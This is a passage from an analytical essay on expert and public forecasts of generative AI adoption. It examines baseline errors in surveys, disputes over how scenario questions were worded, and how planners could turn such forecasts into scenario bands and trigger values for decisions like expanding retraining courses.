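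The public's median for 2030 was 10%. A tenth of the experts gave more than 40%.

Experts with high forecasts often argued that AI was arriving inside software that people already use, such as email and calendars. Even if they are right, the survey figure may not rise much, because it covers time spent "actively using" AI, and people may not notice the AI in their calendar. Experts with low forecasts pointed to plumbers, bartenders and others whose jobs give them little use for a chatbot.

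One panelist with a low forecast questioned the measure, asking whether a legal brief that takes 30 minutes with AI instead of five hours would count as five assisted hours or half an hour. The survey would count half an hour, about 1% of a 40-hour week, although AI has taken over a task that used to fill an eighth of that week. Better AI could therefore keep the measure low.

### The baseline problem

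Panelists saw two figures for current use that didn't match. The background information gave a range of 1.3% to 5.4% of work hours, but the question gave a baseline of 2.0% and described it as the average of that range. The average is 3.35%. Murphy and colleagues explain that the 2.0% came from an earlier version of the study. It matches the midpoint of the August 2024 range of 0.5% to 3.5%.

The researchers then corrected their figures for the faulty question order, raising the midpoint for November 2024 to 4.1%. FRI used the corrected figure when it announced the results.

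| Starting figure | Where it comes from | 18% is |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | Baseline that panelists saw | 9 times as high |
| 3.35% | Midpoint of the range that panelists saw | 5.4 times |
| 4.1% | Corrected midpoint for November 2024 | 4.4 times |
| 6.3% | Midpoint for May 2026 | 2.9 times |

LEAP's white paper contains both published descriptions, "4x" in the abstract and "9 times" in the detailed results, and explains the change of baseline in its footnotes. FRI's launch post compares the 18% with 4.1% and doesn't mention that the panelists had seen 2%.

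Using the corrected figure is reasonable for describing how far AI use would have to rise, but we can't infer from it what the experts would have forecast if they had seen 4.1%, because that depends on how they arrived at 18%. An expert who started from 2% and added 16 points would have said about 20%. One who multiplied by nine would have said 37%, and one who thought in terms of odds, as on an S-curve, about 31%. An expert who ignored the baseline and thought about which jobs suit AI would still have said 18%.

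At least one panelist relied on the old figure. They argued for a high forecast because of the gap between "current usage (2% of work hours)" and the roughly half of all tasks that AI might speed up. FRI could measure how much the baseline affects forecasts by repeating the question and showing each baseline to a random half of the panel.

### The forecast for 2025

The target date for the 4% forecast, the end of 2025, has passed. An expert who believed the 2.0% baseline for September 2024 was predicting that AI use would double in 15 months. But in the corrected series, use had already reached 4.1% by November 2024, so the same forecast implied no growth after that.

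The researchers' range for 2025 was 2.0% to 8.1%, with a midpoint of about 5%. If the odds grew steadily between November 2024 and May 2026, the share was about 5.6% in December 2025. The median forecast was 1 to 1.6 points below these two estimates, though both fall within the typical expert's middle range of 2.5% to 6%.

The panel's forecast of the level was too low, but it probably overestimated growth. The share rose by a little over a third between November 2024 and December 2025, far short of doubling. The outdated baseline may have improved the panel's score, because experts who had seen the 4.1% figure and still expected use to double would have forecast about 8%, a larger error than the panel's.

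The later forecasts look low compared with the new figures. At the pace since November 2024, the share would reach 8% around March 2027, nine months earlier than the median expert expected. It would reach the public's forecast of 10% in early 2028 and 21% by the end of 2030. The forecast that FRI presented as a ninefold rise now requires slightly slower growth than in the past two years. These projections extrapolate several years from 18 months of self-reported data, and growth could slow as AI reaches most of the people whose work suits it.

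### How 18% became 80%

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a widely read annual report from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), has since misstated the forecast. In the highlights that open its chapter on public opinion, it says that experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of US work hours by 2030, compared with the public's 10%.

The body of the same chapter gives the correct 18%, and puts the gap between experts and the public at 8.2 percentage points, not 70. The 80% is almost certainly a slip, since the forecasts of even the most optimistic tenth of the panel start at just over 40%. The body also wrongly gives 18% for 2027, when LEAP's figure is 8%, which makes the experts appear to expect no growth between 2027 and 2030.

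At the recent rate of growth, going from 18% to 80% would take nearly ten years. A company that planned for the highlighted figure would prepare for much faster change than the panel predicted.

### Companionship, classrooms and scientific papers

The work-hours question has one main source, while several polls cover AI companionship and measure different things. The median expert expects 10% of US adults to report using AI for companionship at least once a day by the end of 2027, 15% by the end of 2030 and 30% by the end of 2040. The public expects 20% by 2040.

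Under LEAP's rules, panelists had to predict the result of a poll about using AI for "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships". The baseline they saw, 6% from the AP-NORC poll of July 2025, covered only companionship, which that poll did not define.

Polls from 2026 show how much the definition of companion use could matter. Shimabukuro (2026) cites a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 4% used chatbots for companionship and 10% used them for emotional support or advice. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 27% of adult internet users have social interactions with LLMs. Shimabukuro objects that this definition is too broad, because someone might qualify just by asking ChatGPT for a funny poem about a cat.

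| Poll | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, July 2025 | Companionship, ever | 16% |
| AP-NORC, July 2025 | Companionship, daily | 6% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Companionship | 4% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Elon University, May 2026 | Social, emotional and personal uses, among internet users | 27% |

In Pew's results, counting emotional support as well as companionship would raise the share from 4% to between 10% and 14%, depending on how many people do both. That increase is at least 2.5-fold, so it is at least as large as the growth from 6% to 15% that the experts expect by 2030. Pew's figures aren't limited to daily use, so the comparison is rough, but the definition could plausibly matter as much as five years of growth.

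The rules also let FRI use any credible national poll, such as one from AP-NORC or Pew, from the 12 months before the deadline. FRI will prefer the most recent reliable poll, so if both organizations publish one in 2030, the answer could depend on which came out last. FRI will run its own survey of at least 1,000 adults only if it finds no valid poll.

The Stanford HAI chapter that reports the forecast defines AI companionship in yet another way, as a relationship with a system designed for ongoing emotional and social support. A person who tells ChatGPT about a bad day at work would count under LEAP's rules, but arguably not under this definition.

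One question was about the share of classroom hours that American schoolchildren spend using AI. FRI dropped it because panelists misread it, and it also had no suitable source. FRI told the panelists that no official figures existed, and estimated that students have about 28 hours of lessons a week. If half the students used AI in class for one hour a week, the correct answer would be 1.8%, but a panelist who thought the question was about the share of students would have said 50%.

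The median expert expects the share of "AI-engaged" papers in physics, materials science and medicine to rise from about 3% in 2022 to 30% in 2030. The original study counted papers whose abstracts contained at least one term from a list of AI keywords. The list hasn't been published, so outsiders can't easily repeat the count. If the researchers don't update the study, FRI plans to replicate it or pay someone to do so. A replication with a longer list would find more papers. The method counts papers that criticize AI and misses research that used AI throughout but doesn't mention it in the abstract.

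### Newer waves

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) plans to repeat many of its questions to see how opinions change. It first repeated a question about AI's overall impact by 2040, on a scale from 5 (comparable to a leading brand of windshield wipers) to 10 (comparable to the rise of humans). FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers from summer 2025 and spring 2026. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

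This is weak evidence that the panel would now give higher adoption forecasts too. FRI considers the impact question too subjective to settle, and nobody knows how many work hours 0.2 points on the scale would represent. Neither the published highlights from that wave nor those from the June–July wave include a new forecast for work hours.

The June–July wave included a different measure of how much people depend on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of how much American chatbot users would have to be paid to give up AI for a month. The median expert expected an average of about $450 in 2026.

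Some panelists pointed out that a minority of heavy users raises this average and that new users could lower it. Suppose 100 people value AI at an average of $450 a month, and 50 newcomers value it at $60. The average falls to $320, although more people use AI and its total value to them has risen. The average could therefore fall further below a milestone while adoption grows.

The panel has tended to underestimate short-term progress in AI capabilities. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that a score of 33% meant solving five of 15 problems, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage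 points.

In spring 2026, the experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks up to 3.4 hours long with 80% success. METR reported 3.1 hours on May 8, while the survey was still open. But people can be slow to adopt a capable product, so errors in the capability forecasts don't imply that the panel's adoption forecasts are equally far off.

### A revenue forecast that came due

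The best-documented miss on a figure related to adoption comes from a different survey. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes the survey, which 421 people took between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. One question was about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so for a growing company it is higher than the year's revenue.

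The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey overall, reports in Planned Obsolescence that she predicted about $17 billion, and gives the result as $30.5 billion.

The survey had shown forecasters a baseline of $4.7 billion, which Cotra rounds to $4.5 billion. The baseline relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Later reports put revenue at the end of 2024 at about $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic, a total of about $6.4 billion.

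| Starting figure | Growth to Cotra's $17 billion | Growth to the reported $30.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $4.5 billion | 3.8 times | 6.8 times |
| $6.4 billion | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |

Cotra thinks the forecast came from multiplying the baseline by a plausible growth rate. If so, applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion and cut the miss by more than half. The old baseline also made annual growth look faster than it was. For OpenAI, the largest of the three companies, the period was 16 months, and growth of 6.8 times over 16 months works out at about 4.2 times a year.

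Epoch AI agrees that the baseline contributed to the error but doesn't think it explains all of it. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Most of the remaining error came from revenue growing faster than they expected.

Another possible cause is that people confused annualized revenue with revenue for the whole year. Cotra misread the question this way, and the three companies' total revenue for 2025 was very close to $17 billion. But Cotra concluded that the misreading made no difference, because the baseline was itself an annualized figure. Epoch AI checked the 33 explanations forecasters wrote. Nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and two to the full year, while the other 22 were too vague to tell.

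Starting later helped only a little. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025) collected forecasts from nine people in February 2025. Their combined median was $18.2 billion, and they gave a 25% chance that revenue would exceed $26.2 billion. Because the question relies on "publicly reported" revenue, it may also have to be settled with outdated figures. If a company last disclosed its revenue in August, a judge in December may have to use that figure, just as the survey's organizers had to use an outdated one as the baseline.

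Revenue is also an imperfect measure of adoption, because it depends on how much each paying customer spends as well as how many there are. It rises when companies raise prices, and it leaves out people who use free versions. A forecaster could have predicted the number of users correctly and still have been off by half on revenue.

We can't tell from one result whether forecasters usually underestimate adoption, and there are few others. The AI Digest survey had 11 questions, of which five were about benchmarks, four about OpenAI's risk ratings, one about revenue and one about public concern. None was about how many people use AI or for how many hours. The median forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks but far too high on public concern. Forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. The Forecasting Research Institute's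 *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 38 short-term questions from the institute's 2022 tournament and finds that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. But that tournament was about catastrophic risks, including nuclear war and pandemics, not about adoption.

The next revenue forecasts are for the end of 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new round of the survey, which again includes a question on revenue. Cotra has separately predicted $110 billion in annualized revenue for December 2026, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Cotra describes the $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the $30.5 billion reported for 2025. Fivefold growth would bring revenue to about $150 billion, $40 billion more than Cotra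 predicted.

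## Scenario bands in planning

A labor department can't work out how many retraining places to pay for just from a forecast that generative AI will assist 18% of US work hours by the end of 2030. Planners usually sort possible futures into a few cases and prepare for each one. Some cases are numerical ranges and others are stories, and the two kinds support different conclusions.

### Ranges, stories and bands

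LEAP's typical expert gave a 50% chance that the share would end up between 9% and 28.4%. A planner can use a quantile range like this to see how likely a given level of use is, but not to see what would make the figure high or low, or what else would be true in either case.

A described scenario is a story about a possible future, such as one in which AI agents do most office work and two companies control them. Planners can use it to consider whether a policy would still work in that future. The story doesn't include a probability unless someone estimates one. Each added detail may make the story more convincing, but it also makes the story less likely to come true as written.

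A planning band is a range of some measured quantity within which planners would take the same action. A labor department might keep its current training courses if AI assists less than 10% of work hours and add more above that. The edges depend on what the department can do and how serious its mistakes would be, so they don't have to match the quantiles of any forecast. When the figure rises past an edge, the department knows it should act, but not why the figure rose.

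### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The table condenses the descriptions, which run to several pages.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Largely automated labs improve existing technologies, such as solar cells | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
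| Freelance programming | About half of the jobs that take a person 8 hours | Almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels good enough for a major prize |
| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Cars can go anywhere a human driver can | They can also drive off-road, and are 99.9% safer |
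| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any US home as well as most people | Do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

These scenarios describe what AI can do, and forecasters were to ignore delays in adoption. An AI system has a capability only if it can do the task about as reliably as a professional and for no more than the professional's pay. Firms might therefore make little use of AI even in the rapid scenario, because of regulation or habit.

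### The dispute over the "23% chance"

FRI asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. When FRI launched the panel, it reported these figures in *Introducing LEAP* as the chances experts gave each scenario, though it hadn't asked them for those chances.

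Yarrow, whose criticism of LEAP's wording came up earlier, spotted the problem. The blogger titotal then set out three questions that are easy to confuse:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is the panel to pick "rapid" more often than the other scenarios?
- What share of the panel will pick "rapid"?

Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The forecaster also thinks that the panel's most common choice will be "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't. There are two ways for the panel to pick "rapid", one correct and one mistaken, and their chances add up:

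(0.23 × 0.90) + (0.77 × 0.20) = 0.207 + 0.154 = 36%

A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% probability should therefore answer 36% to the second question. The second figure is higher because progress isn't rapid in the other 77% of cases, where even a modest error rate produces many false alarms.

The calculation also works in reverse, like the correction for a classifier that mistakes human code for AI code. If a forecaster with the same view of the panel answered 23% to the second question, the implied belief in rapid progress would be

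(0.23 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 4%

The third question, the one LEAP asked, needs different assumptions. Suppose the same forecaster expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 10% to choose it otherwise. The probability-weighted average is (0.23 × 80) + (0.77 × 10), or about 26%. According to titotal, LEAP scores this question by squared error, which makes the average the best answer. But a forecaster who gave the most likely result would say 10%.

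Yarrow compares this to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, so a forecaster who sees a 51% chance of an eruption might answer 100%. If answers are scored by squared error, the best answer is 51%, although nobody expects the volcanologists to split that way. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster who took it has admitted to misreading the question.

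FRI corrected its paper and launch post to state that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to say that the rapid scenario best matches the state of AI. Co-author Connacher Murphy had already agreed to add that a scenario only has to be the best match of the three, so nobody has to expect every detail to come true.

The researchers still defend settling the question by a panel's vote. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario has happened, and without a vote there would be no outcome to score the forecasts against. Ezra Karger, a co-author, also argues that it is useful to separate a forecaster's own opinion from what the forecaster expects other experts to think. A forecaster who insists on calling any future "rapid" can still be rewarded for correctly predicting that the others won't. Karger adds that the error has little effect on the paper's five main findings, each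 of which rests on several pieces of evidence.

The first argument is a good reason to ask about the panel, but not only about the panel. titotal points out that an answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has an even chance and trusts the panel completely, or from someone who thinks the panelists will answer at random. titotal suggests asking for the probability of each scenario directly and adding at least one question that can be scored. That would give planners the number they need and still let FRI measure accuracy.

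The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since changed how it asks about panel votes. In spring 2026, it asked LEAP's members for the probability that more than half of them would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. This wording removes the confusion between a probability and a share of votes, but a forecaster still has to allow for the panel being wrong.

### Is the slow scenario slow?

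Yarrow's main objection was that even the slow scenario requires a lot of progress. Respondents could not choose a future in which AI stagnates, and Yarrow thinks that calling a scenario with housework robots "slow" makes rapid progress seem more normal than it is. On Metaculus, the median date for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, though that question has stricter conditions. Yarrow puts the chance of everything in the slow scenario happening by the end of 2030 at well under one in 1,000.

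Murphy replies that "best match" covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario describes, and that some people think AI has already reached that scenario. The evidence is mixed. METR's figures, which the UK government cites, show that by February 2026 AI succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person 12 hours. METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance jobs, but the part of the slow scenario about such jobs was at least close to coming true nearly five years early. Progress on household robots could still be slower than in the scenario.

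Murphy's reply that a stagnant future counts as slow answers the complaint that no scenario covers it. But a planner then can't treat the slow scenario as the least progress to prepare for. For instance, a hospital that relied on that scenario's competent AI assistants for administration would be unprepared if AI stalled in 2026 and the experts voted "slow" for that reason. Murphy also doesn't address the possible effect on respondents, which FRI could measure by showing half of them a set of scenarios that starts with stagnation.

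### What economists expect in each scenario

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by FRI researchers and academic economists, uses the same three scenarios. The researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it. They weighted the economists' answers to correct for the overrepresentation of Europeans and early-career economists.

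On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 12.6% chance, and the public gave it 18.1%. The researchers had asked for the chance that each scenario would be a future expert panel's most common choice, so these figures are answers to the second of titotal's questions. The 14% could overstate the economists' belief in rapid progress. If they expected the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time when progress had been rapid and 5% of the time when it hadn't, their own probability of rapid progress would be about 11%.

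Respondents also saw the average answers from LEAP's first survey, in which experts expected 22.3% of panelists to choose "rapid". Seeing these answers may have pulled their forecasts towards LEAP's, although the economists' forecasts were still well below 22.3%.

Survey respondents then made conditional forecasts, which assume that a given scenario occurs. The table shows the economists' medians, with their overall forecasts in the last column.

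| Forecast for 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Adults in the labor force | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |

Moving from slow to rapid progress triples the share of assisted work hours but adds only 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. Economists often explained small effects on growth by noting that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an aging population and trade wars.

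The gaps between scenarios widen by mid-century. The median economist expects annual growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid, compared with 2% if it is slow. AI experts expect faster growth with rapid progress, at 5.3% a year. The median economist also expects labor force participation, which was 62% in February 2026, to fall by 2050 to 55% with rapid progress and 59.2% with slow progress. The 4.2-point difference between the two scenarios might be due to AI. Karger and colleagues cautiously describe it as about half of the seven-point fall, or around 10 million jobs.

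The ranges around these medians are wide. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, economists' 80% intervals if AI progress is rapid run from 1% to 7% for growth and from 45.5% to 61% for participation in 2050. A planner who used only the medians might prepare for a participation rate of 55% and have no plan for 46%.

### Do economists disagree about AI or about its effects?

If economists mainly disagreed about how fast AI will improve, tracking AI's capabilities would settle much of the argument. Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters' disagreement was about AI, not economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of the variation in growth forecasts came from each source. They fitted a curve to each economist's quantiles and split the total variance into four parts.

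| Source of variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's effects matters about 50 times as much as disagreement about its progress. For participation in 2050, the gap is larger, at 39.7% for effects and 0.2% for progress.

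The method probably exaggerates the contrast. The researchers collected full quantiles only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast, so they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. But economists disagree a lot about how likely those two are. The middle half of them gave slow progress a probability of anywhere from 17% to 60%. Merging the scenarios counts this disagreement about AI as disagreement about growth. A rough calculation from the published medians suggests that it accounts for between 1% and 2% of the total variance. That is several times the 0.3% in the table but far less than 16.1%, so the main result still holds.

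The scenarios are also broad enough that people can agree on the label but imagine different AI. One economist might take "rapid" to mean AI that just meets the description, while another might picture AI far beyond it. Their different growth forecasts would then look like a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think its effect was small, since respondents' written explanations suggest that they read the scenarios similarly.

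LEAP's members answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist among them gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main study, but the median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both.

Capability scenarios are therefore a poor basis for planning around economic growth. If the economists learned that rapid progress wouldn't happen, the standard deviation of their combined forecast for 2030 would fall only from 1.5 to 1.4 percentage points. Planners also can't infer much about AI progress from growth, because annual growth of 3% is inside both the economists' range for rapid progress (1.2% to 5.5%) and their overall range (1% to 4%).

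The scenarios may be more useful for other purposes, such as estimating risks. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP's members estimated many of the risks, including those of catastrophe, under specific progress scenarios. How fast AI improves may matter more for these risks than for growth over five years.

### Government scenarios without probabilities

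Governments have also published scenarios, mostly to test policies rather than to forecast. One of the most detailed sets is *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which Britain's Government Office for Science wrote for the country's policymakers. It describes five futures built from six uncertainties: AI's capability, access to it, its security, its adoption, the jobs it displaces and cooperation between countries. It scores each future from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

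The office had developed the method for an earlier set of scenarios in 2023. Its staff chose five uncertainties and defined two extremes for each, giving 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to find the five most varied and informative. In 2026 the staff separated job displacement from adoption, because a single score had conflated how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs. Four of the new scenarios show the effect of this separation.

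| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Job displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 |

AI is equally capable in the first two scenarios, but it is used much more widely in Open Frontier because anyone can download cheap models. In the third and fourth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. Unemployment stays stable in one because firms keep people involved in most tasks, but reaches recession levels in the other. In the fifth, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and resists human control.

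The Government Office for Science doesn't estimate how likely any of these futures is. It expects the real future to combine parts of several, so it couldn't simply divide 100% between them. LEAP can do so only because its panelists have to choose a single best match. British officials are meant to ask how a policy, such as a retraining scheme, would perform in each future. The scenarios leave out any new UK government action so that officials can see what their own policy would add.

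This is a sensible use of stories. If a retraining scheme works in Slow Burn and Augmented Growth but would run out of money in Transformation Economy, officials have learned something useful without knowing how likely each scenario is. But passing in two scenarios out of three doesn't mean the scheme will probably work, because the experts chose the original set for its variety, and the new one was also meant to challenge officials' assumptions.

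The adoption scores are also not tied to any statistic. A score of 1 means regular use in certain tasks and sectors, with tight limits on what AI may do alone, and a score of 5 means that AI is embedded throughout the economy. Two officials could therefore look at the same country in 2028 and disagree about whether it had reached 3. Even the lowest capability score assumes AI well beyond that of 2026, and Yarrow disliked something similar about LEAP's slow scenario.

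The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) did include a lower case. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, with possible variations on each. The scenarios are defined using the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, a trial set of scales for what AI can do. The OECD intends the scenarios to inform policy decisions, and they also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

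Like LEAP's scenarios, these four concern AI's progress, so a government can use them to ask what it would do if AI stalled or suddenly improved. To plan for a particular level of use, it would also need an assumption about how quickly firms put AI's capabilities to use. The British scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be used more, but the Government Office for Science warns that laws, habits or limited access could prevent this.

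### A single projected path

Budget planners often need one number for each year, which a set of narrative scenarios can't provide. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, has published a projection of this kind. Arnon estimates in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* that AI will make the US economy 1.5% larger by 2035, nearly 3% larger by 2055 and 3.7% larger by 2075 than it would be without AI. The boost to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. The resulting reduction in federal deficits is $400 billion over ten years, according to a very preliminary estimate.

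The calculation multiplies several quantities:

productivity gain = (share of the economy AI could affect) × (share of that worth automating) × (cost savings) × (adoption rate)

Arnon puts the first at 40% and the second at 23%, so AI would affect about 9% of the current economy. The savings start at about 25% of labor costs, and both the savings and the affected share grow over time. The model also accounts for labor being only part of the cost of the work.

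The 40% depends on which tasks count as ones AI could affect. Arnon includes any task if AI could do at least half of it. The economist Daron Acemoglu, using the same ratings, in effect counted only tasks of which AI could do at least 90%, and got 20%. Adding tasks of which AI could do less than half, at a low weight, raises Arnon's share to 48% and the gain by 2075 from 3.7% to 4.4%. The gain rises roughly in proportion to the share, so Acemoglu's 20% would cut it to about 1.9%. The gain by 2075 therefore ranges from about 1.9% to 4.4% depending on the definition, which a single line on a chart doesn't show.

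The adoption rate again depends on whether forecasters count the workers who use AI or the amount of work it assists. Arnon estimates the timing from earlier technologies such as personal computers and the internet, which 40% to 50% of workers were using by the end of their first decade. By May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. But the formula uses the share of profitable tasks that firms have automated, and AI assisted only about 6% of work hours. If a budget office updated the path using the share of workers, it would bring the projected gains forward by years, perhaps wrongly.

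A single path is easy to check and to put into a budget, but it provides no guidance if it turns out to be wrong. In the survey of economists, the economy in 2050 is 25% larger under the rapid scenario than in their central forecast, several times the gain that Arnon projects. A finance ministry could use Arnon's path for its main budget and the rapid scenario to test whether its taxes on wages would still bring in enough money. Arnon also urges considerable caution, since the model leaves out new products and any effect of AI on innovation.

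### Trigger values for the share of work hours

Planners can link a forecast to a decision by choosing trigger values, levels of a measured quantity at which they will change course. Suppose a state labor department runs two-year retraining courses and must decide in January 2028 whether to offer more places. The new students would finish in January 2030, so the department wants to know how much people will be using AI by then.

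Scenario bands can start from the conditional forecasts of Karger and colleagues, in which the median economist expects AI to assist 8.0%, 12.9% or 24.2% of work hours at the beginning of 2030, depending on the scenario. Setting the edges halfway between adjacent forecasts on a logit scale gives three bands, divided at about 10% and 18%.

The department then works back to the decision date. The published share was 6.3% in May 2026. If the odds grow at a constant percentage rate from there, a share that reaches 10% in January 2030 would be about 7.8% in January 2028, and one that reaches 18% would be about 10.3%.

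| Band | January 2028 | January 2030 | What the department does in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low use | Under 7.8% | Under 10% | Keeps its present courses |
| Middle use | 7.8–10.3% | 10–18% | Designs new courses and recruits teachers |
| High use | Over 10.3% | Over 18% | Doubles the number of places |

If the share keeps rising at its pace since November 2024, it would be about 10% in January 2028 and 17% two years later, near the top of the middle band both times. One unusual survey could put the figure above that band, so the department might wait for two quarterly readings in a row above it before spending the money.

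The bands are called low, middle and high rather than slow, moderate and rapid because adoption can lag behind capability. The economists gave only a median for work hours in each scenario, so the overlap between the scenarios on this measure is unknown.

The department should adjust the halfway points for the cost of being wrong. Suppose doubling the places costs $20 million, and having too few places in a high-use world would cost the state $80 million. If doubling would prevent that whole loss, it is worth doing once the chance of high use passes 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. A reading of 10.3% in 2028 is on course for the edge of the high band, which implies a roughly even chance of high use, so the upper trigger should be lower than 10.3%.

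A change of definition can also put the same level of AI use in a different band. Suppose the published figure for January 2028 is 9.0%, the midpoint of the survey's range. If that midpoint is a fifth too high, a new survey that recorded exact minutes would report 7.5%. A third survey might add the time AI agents work unattended, which in this example equals 4% of all work hours.

| What counts as assisted work | Share in January 2028 | Band |
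|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the current survey's range | 9.0% | Middle |
| Exact minutes of active use | 7.5% | Low |
| Those minutes plus unattended work by agents | 11.5% | High |

Depending on the survey, the department would keep its courses as they are, prepare new ones or double its places, although workers are doing the same things in all three cases. It can avoid this by converting the triggers when it changes the measure, provided the two surveys overlap for long enough to show the ratio between their results. If exact minutes give figures a sixth lower than the midpoint, the triggers of 7.8% and 10.3% become 6.5% and 8.6%, and the reading of 7.5% returns to the middle band.

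The forecasts behind the bands may need converting too, because the economists started from the old figure of 3.35% for late 2024 rather than the corrected 4.1%. If they would have expected the same proportional growth in the odds from the higher starting point, the band edges for 2030 would move from 10% and 18% to about 12% and 21%. A share of 19% in January 2030 would then fall in the middle band instead of the high one.
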